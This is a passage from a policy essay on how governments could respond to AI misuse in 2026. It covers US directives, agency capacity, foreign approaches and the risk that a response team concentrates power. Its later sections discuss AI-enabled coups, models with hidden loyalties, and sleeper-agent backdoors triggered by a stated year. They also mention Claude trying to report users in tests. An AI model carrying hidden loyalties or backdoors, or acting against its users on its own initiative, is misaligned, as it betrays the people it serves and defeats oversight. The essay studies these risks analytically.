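| Treasury | Close ties to banks, leadership of the Gold Eagle clearinghouse | Experience with AI before 2026 |
| Energy Department laboratories | Weapons scientists, supercomputers, secure buildings | Authority to investigate or intervene |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Orders that can cut off foreign users overnight | Power over American users |

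In the hospital attack described earlier, the FBI could look for the criminal while CISA warned the remaining hospitals and CAISI worked out what the model had contributed. Someone, probably the White House, would have to coordinate the three agencies on the first morning. Horizon counts seven White House offices or groups of advisers with some say over AI security, and warns that influence among them shifts quickly. One of them, the Office of the National Cyber Director, reportedly led the drafting of the June executive order. It has a few dozen staff and had just lost some of its AI specialists.

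### Executive Order 14409 and its secret benchmark

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is mainly about models that are good at hacking. Treasury, the NSA and CISA are to develop a classified set of tests to measure models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, developers can share such models with the government before releasing them. CISA helps public agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure get better defensive tools, which in some cases include the covered models.

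The idea is to give defenders a head start, much as O'Brien and colleagues proposed. Keeping the benchmark secret makes some sense, because developers can train a model to do well or badly on tests they have seen. But it means independent researchers can't check whether the threshold is in the right place.

The order does not require developers to get a licence before releasing a model, and they may decline to take part. According to Horizon, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, reportedly pushed for this voluntary approach. Most of the leading developers will probably cooperate, since all of them have reasons to stay on good terms with Washington, but the arrangement is weakest against a company that has something to hide.

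Two other gaps would remain even if every company took part. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that gave dangerous help with biological viruses but was mediocre at hacking would not become a covered model. It also measures only what a model can do, not how people are using it, so a government could know that a model can take over a hospital's network and still not learn of the first attack until it was in the news.

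### NSPM-11 and the protection of AI companies

The second directive, a national security presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11, covers how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI and how to protect the companies that supply it. It directs the NSA's AI Security Center to form partnerships with willing developers. The center could attack a company's systems in joint exercises to find weak points, help vet employees, and advise on making data centres more secure.

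This work is useful against the theft of a model's weights, and companies can't easily do it themselves because they don't know which of their employees a foreign intelligence service has approached. The memorandum puts the Director of National Intelligence in charge of setting priorities for intelligence on foreign AI, including other countries' models. This should help attribute attacks by foreign states.

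The rest of the memorandum is mostly about equipping the government. The Energy Department is to commission high-security computing facilities and an AI "test range" for national security work, and the Pentagon is to buy frontier models faster. Horizon's summary mentions no unit that would take charge when an American criminal misuses an American model. The memorandum does not mention the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

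### The NSA or CAISI

Executive Order 14409 does not mention CAISI, which surprised people who had assumed it would lead the government's testing of frontier models. CAISI already had agreements with the main developers and had evaluated foreign models such as DeepSeek V4. The order instead gives CAISI's parent agency, NIST, the right to be consulted on the benchmark and the voluntary framework. The NSA's director decides which models are covered.

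There is a good case for having the NSA assess the cyber abilities of AI models. It has one of the government's largest groups of cyber specialists, and because it breaks into foreign networks, it can recognise which of a model's abilities would help a real attacker. Its staff already have clearances and classified computers. By contrast, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had just over 20 employees in late 2025, and they also worked on biological risks, standards and the security of AI agents.

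OpenAI and others in the industry argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations, with a more central role for CAISI. They have an interest in the outcome, since CAISI is a small office with no legal powers and is easy for companies to work with. But their argument has merit, because the NSA classifies much of what it learns, and the engineer who has to repair a hospital's software usually has no clearance. The NSA's skills are also of limited use for biology.

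CAISI and the NSA already work together on evaluations, so the government does not have to give all the work to one of them. CAISI could deal with the companies and publish what is safe to publish, while NSA staff ran the tests that depend on secret intelligence. The Energy Department's laboratories could take the chemical, biological and nuclear tests. In 2025, when CAISI's future was also in doubt, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested that such work could go to that department. Any of these arrangements would provide only testing, and someone else would have to respond to an attack. Whether civilian control would also guard against abuse is discussed under the limits on a team's power.

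### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the group will consult companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations, and answer to the president and Wiles.

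The AI force that Trump created is closer to a committee than to the Space Force, the military branch he had said in September he would model it on. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the force had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The force's charter also requires it to review how the government hears about hacks and other incidents, and to recommend ways of strengthening the federal response "under existing authorities".

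The review of incident reporting could be very useful, because a response team depends on someone receiving the reports. But the group may consider only existing authorities, so it can't recommend the power over developers that current law lacks. It could still recommend quicker contact between agencies, regular exercises or a named lead for each kind of crisis, none of which needs new legislation.

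Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and later led the federal prosecutors in Manhattan. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) notes that he has no background in the technology industry. His experience investigating powerful companies may matter as much, if he has people around him who understand the models. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027. As of late November 2026, the Force did not appear to have published anything.

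### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department has since created the Super Intelligence Task Force, whose stated purpose comes closer to countering misuse. Attorney General Todd Blanche established it in a memorandum of October 13 and announced it on November 5. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the memorandum covers misuse by foreign states, international criminal organisations, and "individual or corporate actors" who break the law. The last phrase is broad enough to include the managers of an AI company.

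The six tasks in the memorandum are mostly coordination. The group will organise criminal and civil cases that involve AI, stop different offices from pursuing the same suspect separately, and propose priorities. It will also deal with the Super Intelligence Force, draw up guidance for prosecutors, and advise on legislation that supports AI "without burdensome regulation". The FBI and the department's National Security Division have seats on the group, which gives it access to people who can investigate and make arrests.

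If the group asks, prosecutors are to notify it when they open a case involving AI and again before they bring charges or settle. National Law Review points out that this could slow investigations and gives defence lawyers another place to lobby. To limit the delay, the memorandum allows prosecutors to skip the notice if there is an imminent threat to public safety or a risk of losing evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

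In the hospital attack, the task force could settle disputes within the Justice Department over when to close the account, but not disputes with outside agencies such as CISA and the NSA. The task force does no monitoring of its own, so it would learn of the attack only after someone else had recognised that AI was involved.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best public example of a government body that understands frontier models from its own work. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff, several times as many as its US counterpart, CAISI, had in 2025. That year, the institute set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study how criminals use AI.

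AISI can therefore do part of the detection by warning of coming dangers. It does not monitor what customers do with models, and it has no power to demand records or close an account. During an attack, the National Cyber Security Centre and the police would have to act on what AISI knew. AISI's access to models also depends on the consent of developers, the most important of which are American.

The British government also has a National Capabilities Assessment, which examines what the state could do in a wide range of emergencies. If it included the misuse of AI among those emergencies, such an assessment could compare the response functions a country needs with those it has, which Mengesha and colleagues' method does not do. Someone would still have to pay to fill any gaps it found.

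The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator with formal powers over developers, including the power to seek a model's withdrawal. It has well over 100 staff, but many of them work on promoting AI, research funding or other policy. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the office to a dangerous model.

The office will learn of some incidents quickly if companies follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The code sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The AI Act itself does not include these fixed deadlines. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies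 a little less afraid of reporting to their own regulator.

Developers who follow the code must also estimate when their models will pass the highest level of danger they have defined. If the estimates are reasonably accurate, officials could have more warning than the roughly four months it takes open-weight models to catch up with a leading model. But the AI Office can't arrest a hacker or run intelligence operations against a foreign state. Those jobs belong to the 27 member countries, which differ greatly in their ability to do them.

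### China's four phases

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security incidents as dangers that need monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes caused by AI, as well as ordinary software failures.

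A separate Emergency Response Law divides the work on any emergency into four phases. In September 2025, TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, issued guidance that applies them to generative AI:

1. Prevention and preparedness, in which companies invest in emergency measures before anything goes wrong.
2. Monitoring and early warning, for which the guidance recommends automatic checks on what users ask a model and what it answers.
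3. Response and rescue, in which companies act quickly on an emergency they have identified.
4. Recovery and reconstruction, in which they assess how well they responded.

The guidance sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and it covers both cyberattacks carried out with AI and tampering with the models themselves. A Chinese developer in the hospital scenario would therefore have instructions for most of the morning's work. But the instructions are for the company, and the guidance doesn't create a public team with the skills to check what the company reports. An obvious candidate would be China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, which helped TC260 write a broader framework on AI risks.

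Chinese rules also focus on other dangers. Public chatbots that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment before release, and one of its main tests is whether they uphold "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing measures deal mainly with content and ordinary security, and less with catastrophes. Testing appears to be widening. In November 2025 a government-affiliated research institute reported on fifteen Chinese code-writing models and rated two of them high risk, partly because of how often people without expertise could use them to produce complete attack code.

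Zhang and colleagues propose requiring developers to commit in advance to specific safety measures if a model passes a set level of danger. They compare such commitments to fire-resistant buildings, as opposed to fire escapes. The comparison accurately reflects the proposal's limits, because the commitments would strengthen the first two phases but do little for the third. China's state can order a company to suspend a service, so it probably has the legal power it needs. It is harder to tell whether it has a team that could quickly work out what to suspend, because its security agencies may not publicize such staff.

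### Pay, passports and clearances

All of these bodies need people who understand how frontier models work, but most such people are employed elsewhere. In November 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published *Building AI Surge Capacity*, which studies how the American government could borrow these experts in an emergency. The paper, republished by the legal research group LawAI, is based largely on interviews and public documents because no complete list of the government's AI experts exists, and agencies often don't know whom the others employ.

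Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring enough experts as permanent staff. The LawAI report says that top researchers at the leading companies can earn seven or even eight figures a year, while federal salaries stop at six. A researcher paid $2 million would cost as much as ten officials paid $200,000 each. Most of the people a response team needs are less famous and earn less, but the pay gap is still wide at senior levels.

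Permanent staff can also fall behind, since the company that built a new model knows it best. A government would also pay for specialists in problems that may not arise. The Department of Homeland Security recruited about 50 people for an AI corps in a 2024 hiring sprint, but a number of them resigned or took the Trump administration's offer to leave.

Hiring somebody after a crisis begins is slow even when the pay is acceptable. The report gives rough times for each step, some of them estimates from people who have done the work:

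| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Hire an expert by one of the faster routes | 3 to 6 months |
| Obtain a Secret clearance | Several months |
| Obtain a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence | At least 6 months, often a year or more |
| Provide a computer, a building pass and access to files | A few weeks |
| Set up a contract that keeps several suppliers on call | Several months or more |
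| Order work under a contract that already exists | A few weeks to 2 months |

Some of these steps can overlap, but an expert who applied for a Top Secret clearance on the day a leading model first showed a dangerous ability would probably still be waiting when an open-weight model had the same ability.

The citizenship rule for clearances also excludes many researchers at the leading companies. Past drug use can rule out others, and agencies apply different standards to it. An expert who already has a clearance may have to wait weeks or months for a second agency to accept it.

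The faster hiring routes all have restrictions. One lets universities and non-profit organisations lend staff to the government and share the cost, but excludes for-profit companies. Another lets the government bring in company employees as "experts" or "consultants", but they may not do work that the agency's regular staff already do. A third allows a wider range of work but no cost sharing.

### A reserve for emergencies

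The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's main proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. It would resemble the nuclear response team, whose members keep their jobs at the weapons laboratories. An office in one agency would choose experts for particular skills and get them security clearances in advance. They would keep working for their usual employers and take part in perhaps two joint exercises a year until the government called them up. Each could then serve up to 130 days in a year, with job protection like that of military reservists.

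Under this arrangement, experts go through the long wait for a clearance before a crisis, their knowledge stays current, and the government pays most of the cost only when it needs them. The exercises matter because civilian reserves often fail through poor coordination, according to former officials who spoke to the researchers. People who have never worked together may not know who is in charge.

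A reserve doesn't have to be very large. Keeping ten experts on duty around the clock means filling 210 eight-hour shifts a week, which takes 42 people if each works five shifts. The reserve would need more than 42 members, because some would be ill, have the wrong skills or be unable to leave their jobs. By the same arithmetic, CAISI's 20 or so employees could keep fewer than five people on duty, and only if they stopped all their other work.

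The last problem could be serious. If a new jailbreak works on several companies' models, those companies will most need their security staff just when the government calls them up. The LawAI report acknowledges that employers may resist. It also reports that several researchers at leading companies said they would be less willing to work for the Department of Homeland Security, one possible host for the corps. The White House would be more attractive but might drop the project after an election.

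A second option is for the government to sign contracts with several suppliers in advance and place orders when it needs them, as its disaster agency already does for emergency goods and services. Contracts avoid some hiring rules and can start under an ordinary budget. But an order can still take weeks, and contractors are not allowed to make decisions that belong to public officials. Existing AI contracts seem to be mainly for modernising agencies' computer systems, so most agencies would need new contracts.

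The report also recommends speeding up clearances by adding investigators, having agencies accept each other's clearances, and making wider use of interim clearances, which let people start while the full check continues and can save several months. It also recommends relaxing, or at least standardising, the rules on past drug use. Adding investigators is probably the safest of these measures, because foreign spies would try hard to join a response team and a quick check is more likely to miss them.

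The US government has already adopted something like the main proposal. Under NSPM-11, the Office of Personnel Management must create an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a vetted pool of outside AI experts. The office knows federal hiring rules better than anyone, and its director, Scott Kupor, is one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, but it does not run emergencies. The reserve will be of little use in an emergency unless its members already have clearances and agencies have agreed who may call them up and whom they will report to.

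### CISA's missing third

A reserve also needs permanent staff to receive it. By June 2026, CISA had lost about a third of its workforce in a year, according to Horizon. It had not recently had a Senate-confirmed director and was on its third acting one. Executive Order 14409 nevertheless gave it more work, including issuing stricter orders to civilian agencies, providing them with new defensive tools, and sharing in the work on the secret benchmark.

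Outside AI experts can't easily replace the people who left. A researcher from a frontier company may quickly understand how a criminal got around a model's safeguards, but won't know which engineer to call at a water company or how a small hospital runs its backups. If a government built an excellent reserve of these experts while CISA shrank, it might identify the model a criminal used faster but take longer to warn the hospitals.

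Hiring offices are also short-staffed, and many hiring managers know too little about AI to tell a strong candidate from a weak one, especially since some good researchers have only a first degree. The LawAI report therefore recommends recruiting specialists to find and assess other AI experts. Horizon's guide describes the same problem, though Horizon has an interest in describing a shortage because it launched a fellowship to place AI experts in federal offices when it released the guide.

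### Investigators on loan from the suspect

The government's dependence on companies does the least harm when the misuser is an outside customer. If a criminal uses Claude to attack hospitals, a reservist who works at Anthropic knows how the account records work and wants the attack to stop. But if the suspects are Anthropic's own managers, the reservist would be investigating the people who decide whether he is promoted. He probably also owns shares in the company, which could lose much of their value if he found evidence of misuse.

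American conflict-of-interest rules would normally require an official in this position to sell the shares or stay out of the case. Few people would sell their shares for three weeks' work. The reserve proposal therefore classes its members as special government employees, who face less strict rules. It also suggests that companies top up the lower federal salary as far as the law allows, including with continued awards of shares. This would make recruitment easier, but an investigator could then be receiving pay from a company while investigating it.

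The LawAI report recommends screens that keep reservists away from certain information and decisions. A simple rule would bar them from cases involving their own employer or a company whose shares they hold, but this would exclude the people who know the model best. A competitor's employees understand similar systems, but their employer might profit from the investigation and would want to see the other company's secrets. Large investors complicate matters further. Amazon, for example, reported Fable's weakness to the government while owning a large stake in the company that made Fable.

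Companies also supply the models that a response team would use. The Energy Department's laboratories were the first to run frontier models on classified systems, and they use OpenAI's models among others. The NSA and Cyber Command are studying how to put leading commercial models on the most secret networks. A copy that runs on the government's own computers would keep working if its developer had a dispute with the government, though it would soon be out of date. A model that the team reached over the internet would be much less dependable, because the developer could close the account. The developer could also see what the investigators were asking.

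The government can also cut off its own access to AI tools. When it told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in early 2026, it deprived them of some of the best available tools for finding software flaws. A response team should have at least two suppliers, and an open-weight model on its own machines in case both suppliers become unavailable or their filters block its work. Hugging Face had to find such a model during an emergency.

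### Nobody else has the knowledge

Defenders of close cooperation reply that the government has no alternative. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found that most of the relevant expertise is outside government, concentrated most heavily in private companies. Academics may know the theory without having run a system that serves millions of people. A team that excluded company staff to stay independent might know too little to detect a company's misuse of AI.

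The reply is right about some tasks. Shutting a model down would probably require the developer's engineers, who can also explain an odd entry in the company's records in minutes. The reply is less convincing about the investigation itself. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI let in outside researchers, who reconstructed much of the intrusion in six days despite the limits the company set. AISI's tests likewise show that public employees can judge a frontier model when a developer gives them access.

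Experts also work at federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and RAND, which operate between government and industry. These centres work on the security of AI models and have many staff with clearances, and the report considers them the easiest source of help in the near term. They have too few experts to handle a large crisis alone, but an inquiry into one company's managers would not need hundreds of people.

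American contracting rules sensibly require an agency that uses contractors for important work to have enough experienced employees of its own to judge the results and suggest alternatives. Applying this standard to AI companies would require a permanent group that could read a developer's records, repeat some of its tests and notice when an explanation made no sense. The group could borrow company engineers to help with the hospital attack, but work without them when a company was under suspicion. In an investigation of a company, it might also recruit former employees, who know the systems and no longer answer to the managers, though it would have to check whether they still owned shares.

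## How a response team could concentrate power

A public body that could read any AI developer's records and act on them within hours would be useful to an honest government. It would be just as useful to a president who wanted to harass his critics or stay in office after losing an election. The danger is concentration of power, a shift of control over others to a few people who escape the checks that would normally restrain them. The argument that a response team would add to this danger has four premises:

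1. The team needs access, data or AI tools that others lack.
2. Officials can turn these on opponents at home.
3. AI reduces the number of people whose cooperation an abuse requires, and so the chance that somebody refuses.
4. Courts and legislatures act more slowly than the team.

The danger is much smaller if any of these conditions does not hold. Officials can do little harm at home with a tool that works only abroad, and if an abuse needs thousands of willing helpers, one of them will probably expose it.

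Much of the theory behind the argument comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. The paper examines how a small group, in a government or an AI company, could use advanced AI to seize power. It describes three mechanisms: exclusive access to powerful AI, AI that is loyal to one leader, and AI with hidden loyalties.

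### Access that others lack

To recognise a new kind of attack, a response team would want access to the leading models without their safeguards, account records from several developers, and a collection of unfixed jailbreaks. Hardly anyone outside the team would have all three.

Davidson and colleagues think exclusive access to advanced AI is dangerous because the AI may be able to find flaws in an army's computers, design weapons, plan a political strategy or write propaganda. Many copies can also run at once, so whoever controls the AI gets the equivalent of a large staff of hackers and strategists, while their opponents have only people or weaker AI. If AI comes to do most of the research on the next generation of AI, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival can catch up.

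The American government's access to AI models is already growing. In August 2026 officials told OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers that the government would review new models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The reviews are meant to prevent anyone from using the models to make biological weapons, break into classified systems or attack the networks that control nuclear weapons. These are good reasons, but the reviewers will also learn what each model can do, possibly well before the public does.

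One objection to this premise is that the team's advantage in models would be brief, because open-weight models catch up within months, and that a team doesn't need a better model than everyone else's to trace an attacker. This is a good objection as long as the gap stays short. It doesn't apply to account records or unfixed jailbreaks, which don't become public after a few months, so the premise is stronger for data than for models.

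### Did the NSA keep Mythos for itself?

The reports only partly support the view that the events of June 2026 gave the NSA exclusive access in practice, in that it kept using Anthropic's Mythos 5 for hacking while the public lost access.

The claim about hacking comes from the Financial Times. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the newspaper reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* more cautiously describes the same work as exploring offensive uses, and says it is unclear whether the NSA has used the model in live operations. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* appeared on June 5, four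 days before Anthropic released Mythos 5, so the reports must concern an earlier version, Mythos Preview, which was never open to the public.

Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 in the shutdown that followed the government's export-control order, according to two anonymous sources in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One of them said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos confirmed to Bloomberg that they still had Mythos Preview, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had invited to join the programme, learned that it would no longer get access.

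A privileged group, which may have included the NSA, kept a powerful model, but the government's order also deprived government analysts of the newest version. This looks more like poor coordination than a plan to monopolise AI.

The model's reputation also grew as people repeated accounts of what it had done. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* reports that an unnamed official later told the Associated Press that the model had found certain flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Mythos was being used in an authorised test of the government's own networks.

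Better evidence of unequal access comes from two months earlier. In April, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations but named only 12. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cites two sources who said that the NSA was using it. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify this. CISA did not have the model, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

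If these reports are right, an agency that breaks into foreign networks had a powerful hacking tool before the civilian agency that protects American networks did, and outsiders couldn't tell who else had it. But Anthropic chose the recipients, so a company was the first to have exclusive access.

### From Soviet agents to domestic critics

In 1956 the FBI started a secret programme, COINTELPRO, to disrupt the American Communist Party, which had ties to the Soviet Union. Over the next twelve years the FBI extended it to a socialist party, the Ku Klux Klan, black civil rights and nationalist groups, and the student left. Agents spread false rumours, sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and friendships, and tried to get people fired. In 1964 they sent Martin Luther King recordings from hotel rooms they had bugged, with a letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

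The public learned of the programme only because burglars broke into a small FBI office in Pennsylvania in March 1971 and posted the files to newspapers. The FBI ended it the next month. A Senate committee under Frank Church then investigated the intelligence agencies and reported in 1976. The Church Committee counted 2,370 COINTELPRO actions that headquarters had approved. It also found that:

- the FBI's headquarters held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files;
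- the CIA had opened and photographed almost a quarter of a million letters;
- the NSA had obtained millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies;
- presidents of both parties, from Roosevelt to Nixon, had asked for or received political intelligence.

The closest precedent for an AI response team is a secret arrangement under which telegraph companies gave the government copies of telegrams for almost thirty years. The companies handed them over without warrants because officials had told them it would help national security. AI companies hold much more revealing records, since people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and political plans.

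Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. In doing so, it also collects messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. FBI agents can search the collected messages for an American's name, email address or phone number if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

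In May 2023 the government released a court opinion showing that the FBI had searched this data improperly more than 278,000 times, mostly in 2020 and early 2021. Agents had looked up people suspected of joining the January 6 riot, people arrested during the protests after George Floyd's murder, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who searched for the donors thought foreigners were trying to influence the campaign, but only eight of the search terms had enough of a foreign connection to justify a search. In 2022 agents also improperly looked up a state judge who had complained about a police chief, and a US senator.

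The number of searches has since fallen sharply. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted almost 3 million FBI searches for Americans in the year to November 2021, about 119,000 the following year, 57,000 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. These totals include proper searches as well as improper ones. The drop is partly because the FBI changed its software so that agents had to opt in to searching Section 702 data, which they had often searched by default.

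About 1.9 million of the search terms in the 2021 total related to possible victims of foreign hackers who had tried to break into critical infrastructure. An AI response team would need the same kind of search for a good reason, to warn victims. But officials who can look up 1.9 million victims in a few months can use the same system to look up 19,000 donors.

The record supports the premise, but it also contains the best objection. The FBI persecuted King without any AI, and a government that wants to persecute its opponents already has the FBI, the tax authorities and prosecutors. A few hundred specialists in AI misuse might add little to that power. Most of the improper Section 702 searches also seem to have come from carelessness or misunderstanding, and oversight found and reduced them.

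This objection is a good answer to the claim that a response team would create a new kind of danger, but a weaker answer to the claim that it would make abuse easier. Chatbot records are a new source of information about people, and the FBI normally needs a warrant to read them. A team that could routinely collect them to look for attackers would remove that obstacle. Oversight bodies also took a long time to discover COINTELPRO, and burglars exposed it before they did.

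### Fewer people to say no

Surveillance and repression take a lot of work. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and it depended on even more informants. Even dictators have needed soldiers to guard the streets and clerks to process the files, and these people sometimes refuse. Davidson and colleagues think this need for cooperation is one of the main protections against a seizure of power, and that advanced AI could remove it.

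The most direct way to concentrate power is to replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal to one leader. A police officer may refuse an illegal order because he swore an oath to a constitution, fears prosecution or has a cousin among the protesters. An AI system that takes over his work has whatever loyalties its training gives it. If a head of state can have it trained to obey him even when he breaks the law, he no longer has to persuade officers to go along. Since many agencies might use the same model, a single decision about its training could affect all of them.

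An illegal order is more likely to be carried out quietly when it needs fewer people's help. Suppose it needs 50 officials, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that none of them does either is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. If AI reduces the number of officials needed to five, the chance rises to about 77 percent.

But people in the same office influence each other, so their decisions are rarely independent. When asked about the legality of COINTELPRO, William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's domestic intelligence division for much of the program, told the Church Committee, "Never once did I hear anybody, including myself, raise the question". The average chance of refusal would still be 5 percent if half of all agencies had a culture in which nobody refuses and officials in the other half each had a 10 percent chance of refusing.

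| People needed | Everyone obeys, if decisions are independent | Everyone obeys, if half of agencies never refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 percent | 50 percent |
| 5 | 77 percent | 80 percent |

With these invented numbers, AI still makes the abuse more likely to succeed, but much of the protection was already missing. This is the strongest reply to the premise because it suggests that the danger depends at least as much on an agency's culture as on its size.

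Officials do sometimes refuse, especially senior ones. In 1970 President Nixon approved a plan for burglaries and mail opening against domestic radicals, then withdrew it within days, largely because the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, objected. Hoover had little regard for civil liberties and seems to have objected because he feared exposure. In 1972 the head of the Internal Revenue Service refused to investigate a list of Nixon's political enemies.

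An AI system could also refuse illegal orders more reliably than people do. If a developer trains a model to reject them, every copy does so, at any hour and under pressure from superiors. In tests, Anthropic's Claude has even tried to report users' wrongdoing. But whoever controls the training can remove such behaviour, and a response team would have a good reason to ask for a version without refusals, because the team needs to see what an attacker could do.

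Hidden loyalties would be harder to notice. An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it while secretly advancing the interests of someone else, such as the chief executive whose company trained it, a rogue engineer or a foreign government. It could behave perfectly in tests and act on that loyalty only when a real opportunity arose. If the system helped to train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

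Nobody has found such a loyalty in a model that a government uses, but the techniques needed to create one exist. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. But in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden aim, and three of them found it. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data and could only talk to it. This suggests that outsiders can find a hidden loyalty if they have good access, but it was only one test, and its designers were not trying as hard to hide the aim as a real plotter would.

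The danger of concentrated power would come from the response team's supplier. The team would use commercial models to read logs and recommend which accounts to close. If a developer's model overlooked evidence against that developer, the staff might never notice, and the developer's managers would have hidden influence over the team meant to oversee them.

### When the company refuses

In early 2026 an AI company refused a government demand, as an official might refuse an order. Anthropic, then the only company supplying AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it an ultimatum to allow "all lawful uses", according to the New York Times article *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026).

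Anthropic held to its limits, so the government banned its products from federal agencies and labelled it a supply chain risk. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that President Trump also threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the changeover. Warner said the penalties raised doubts about whether analysis or politics was driving national security decisions. Some workers at OpenAI and Google sided with Anthropic.

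There is a reasonable case for Hegseth's demand. Voters elect a president and Congress, not Anthropic's managers, to decide how the armed forces fight. A general cannot plan a campaign around software whose supplier may object halfway through. If a use of AI is bad enough to forbid, Congress can forbid it for every supplier.

Limiting use to what is "lawful" still permits a great deal. American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could combine these with other public traces to work out where millions of people go and whom they meet. Lawmakers may have seen no need to forbid this when it would have taken thousands of analysts. The contract terms therefore restricted some uses that the law did not yet restrict.

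The refusal had mixed results. OpenAI made its own agreement to supply classified systems, which shows that one company's refusal does little to protect the public if a competitor will take the work. But the government wanted the best model, and by April, according to Axios, the military was widening its use of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that they endangered national security. A nearly complete NSA contract reportedly barred the model from processing Americans' data and left out the "any lawful use" wording. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which relays these details from the New York Times, adds that the White House wanted to use the contract as a template for other companies.

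If the NSA signed those terms, a supplier slowed a possible abuse. This is evidence that someone can still be in a position to refuse when a government uses AI, because the government needs the developer's cooperation. But this check works only while the government depends on the developer's servers or engineers. An agency with its own copy of the weights could ignore the contract, and outsiders might not find out.

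### How quickly a judge can act

The June 2026 order worked within hours, and the government lifted it before any court had ruled. A government could use a similar order against a company that offended it, and the company might give in before a judge had reviewed the case.

Three days after the order, Hoefer argued that each such decision becomes a precedent, and that a set of precedents can gradually start to work like a rule before anyone has proposed one or consulted the public. A legislature that waits for the facts may then have to undo an established practice.

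American courts can act quickly, however. On January 27, 2017, President Trump barred travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries, and the next day a judge in Brooklyn stopped the government from deporting people who had already arrived. President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later, forcing him to return them. If a company challenged an order to withdraw an AI model, a court could probably consider the order within a day or two.

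In both cases the people affected knew what had happened and had lawyers. Secret surveillance is harder to contest because its targets may not know about it. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 from lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not prove that the government was intercepting their messages. The improper searches of 2020 and 2021 became public two or three years later, after the FBI had begun to change its system. So the last premise is about right for a team that reads people's records in secret, but considerably weaker for one that closes accounts or withdraws models, because users notice at once.

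### Despotic and absent states

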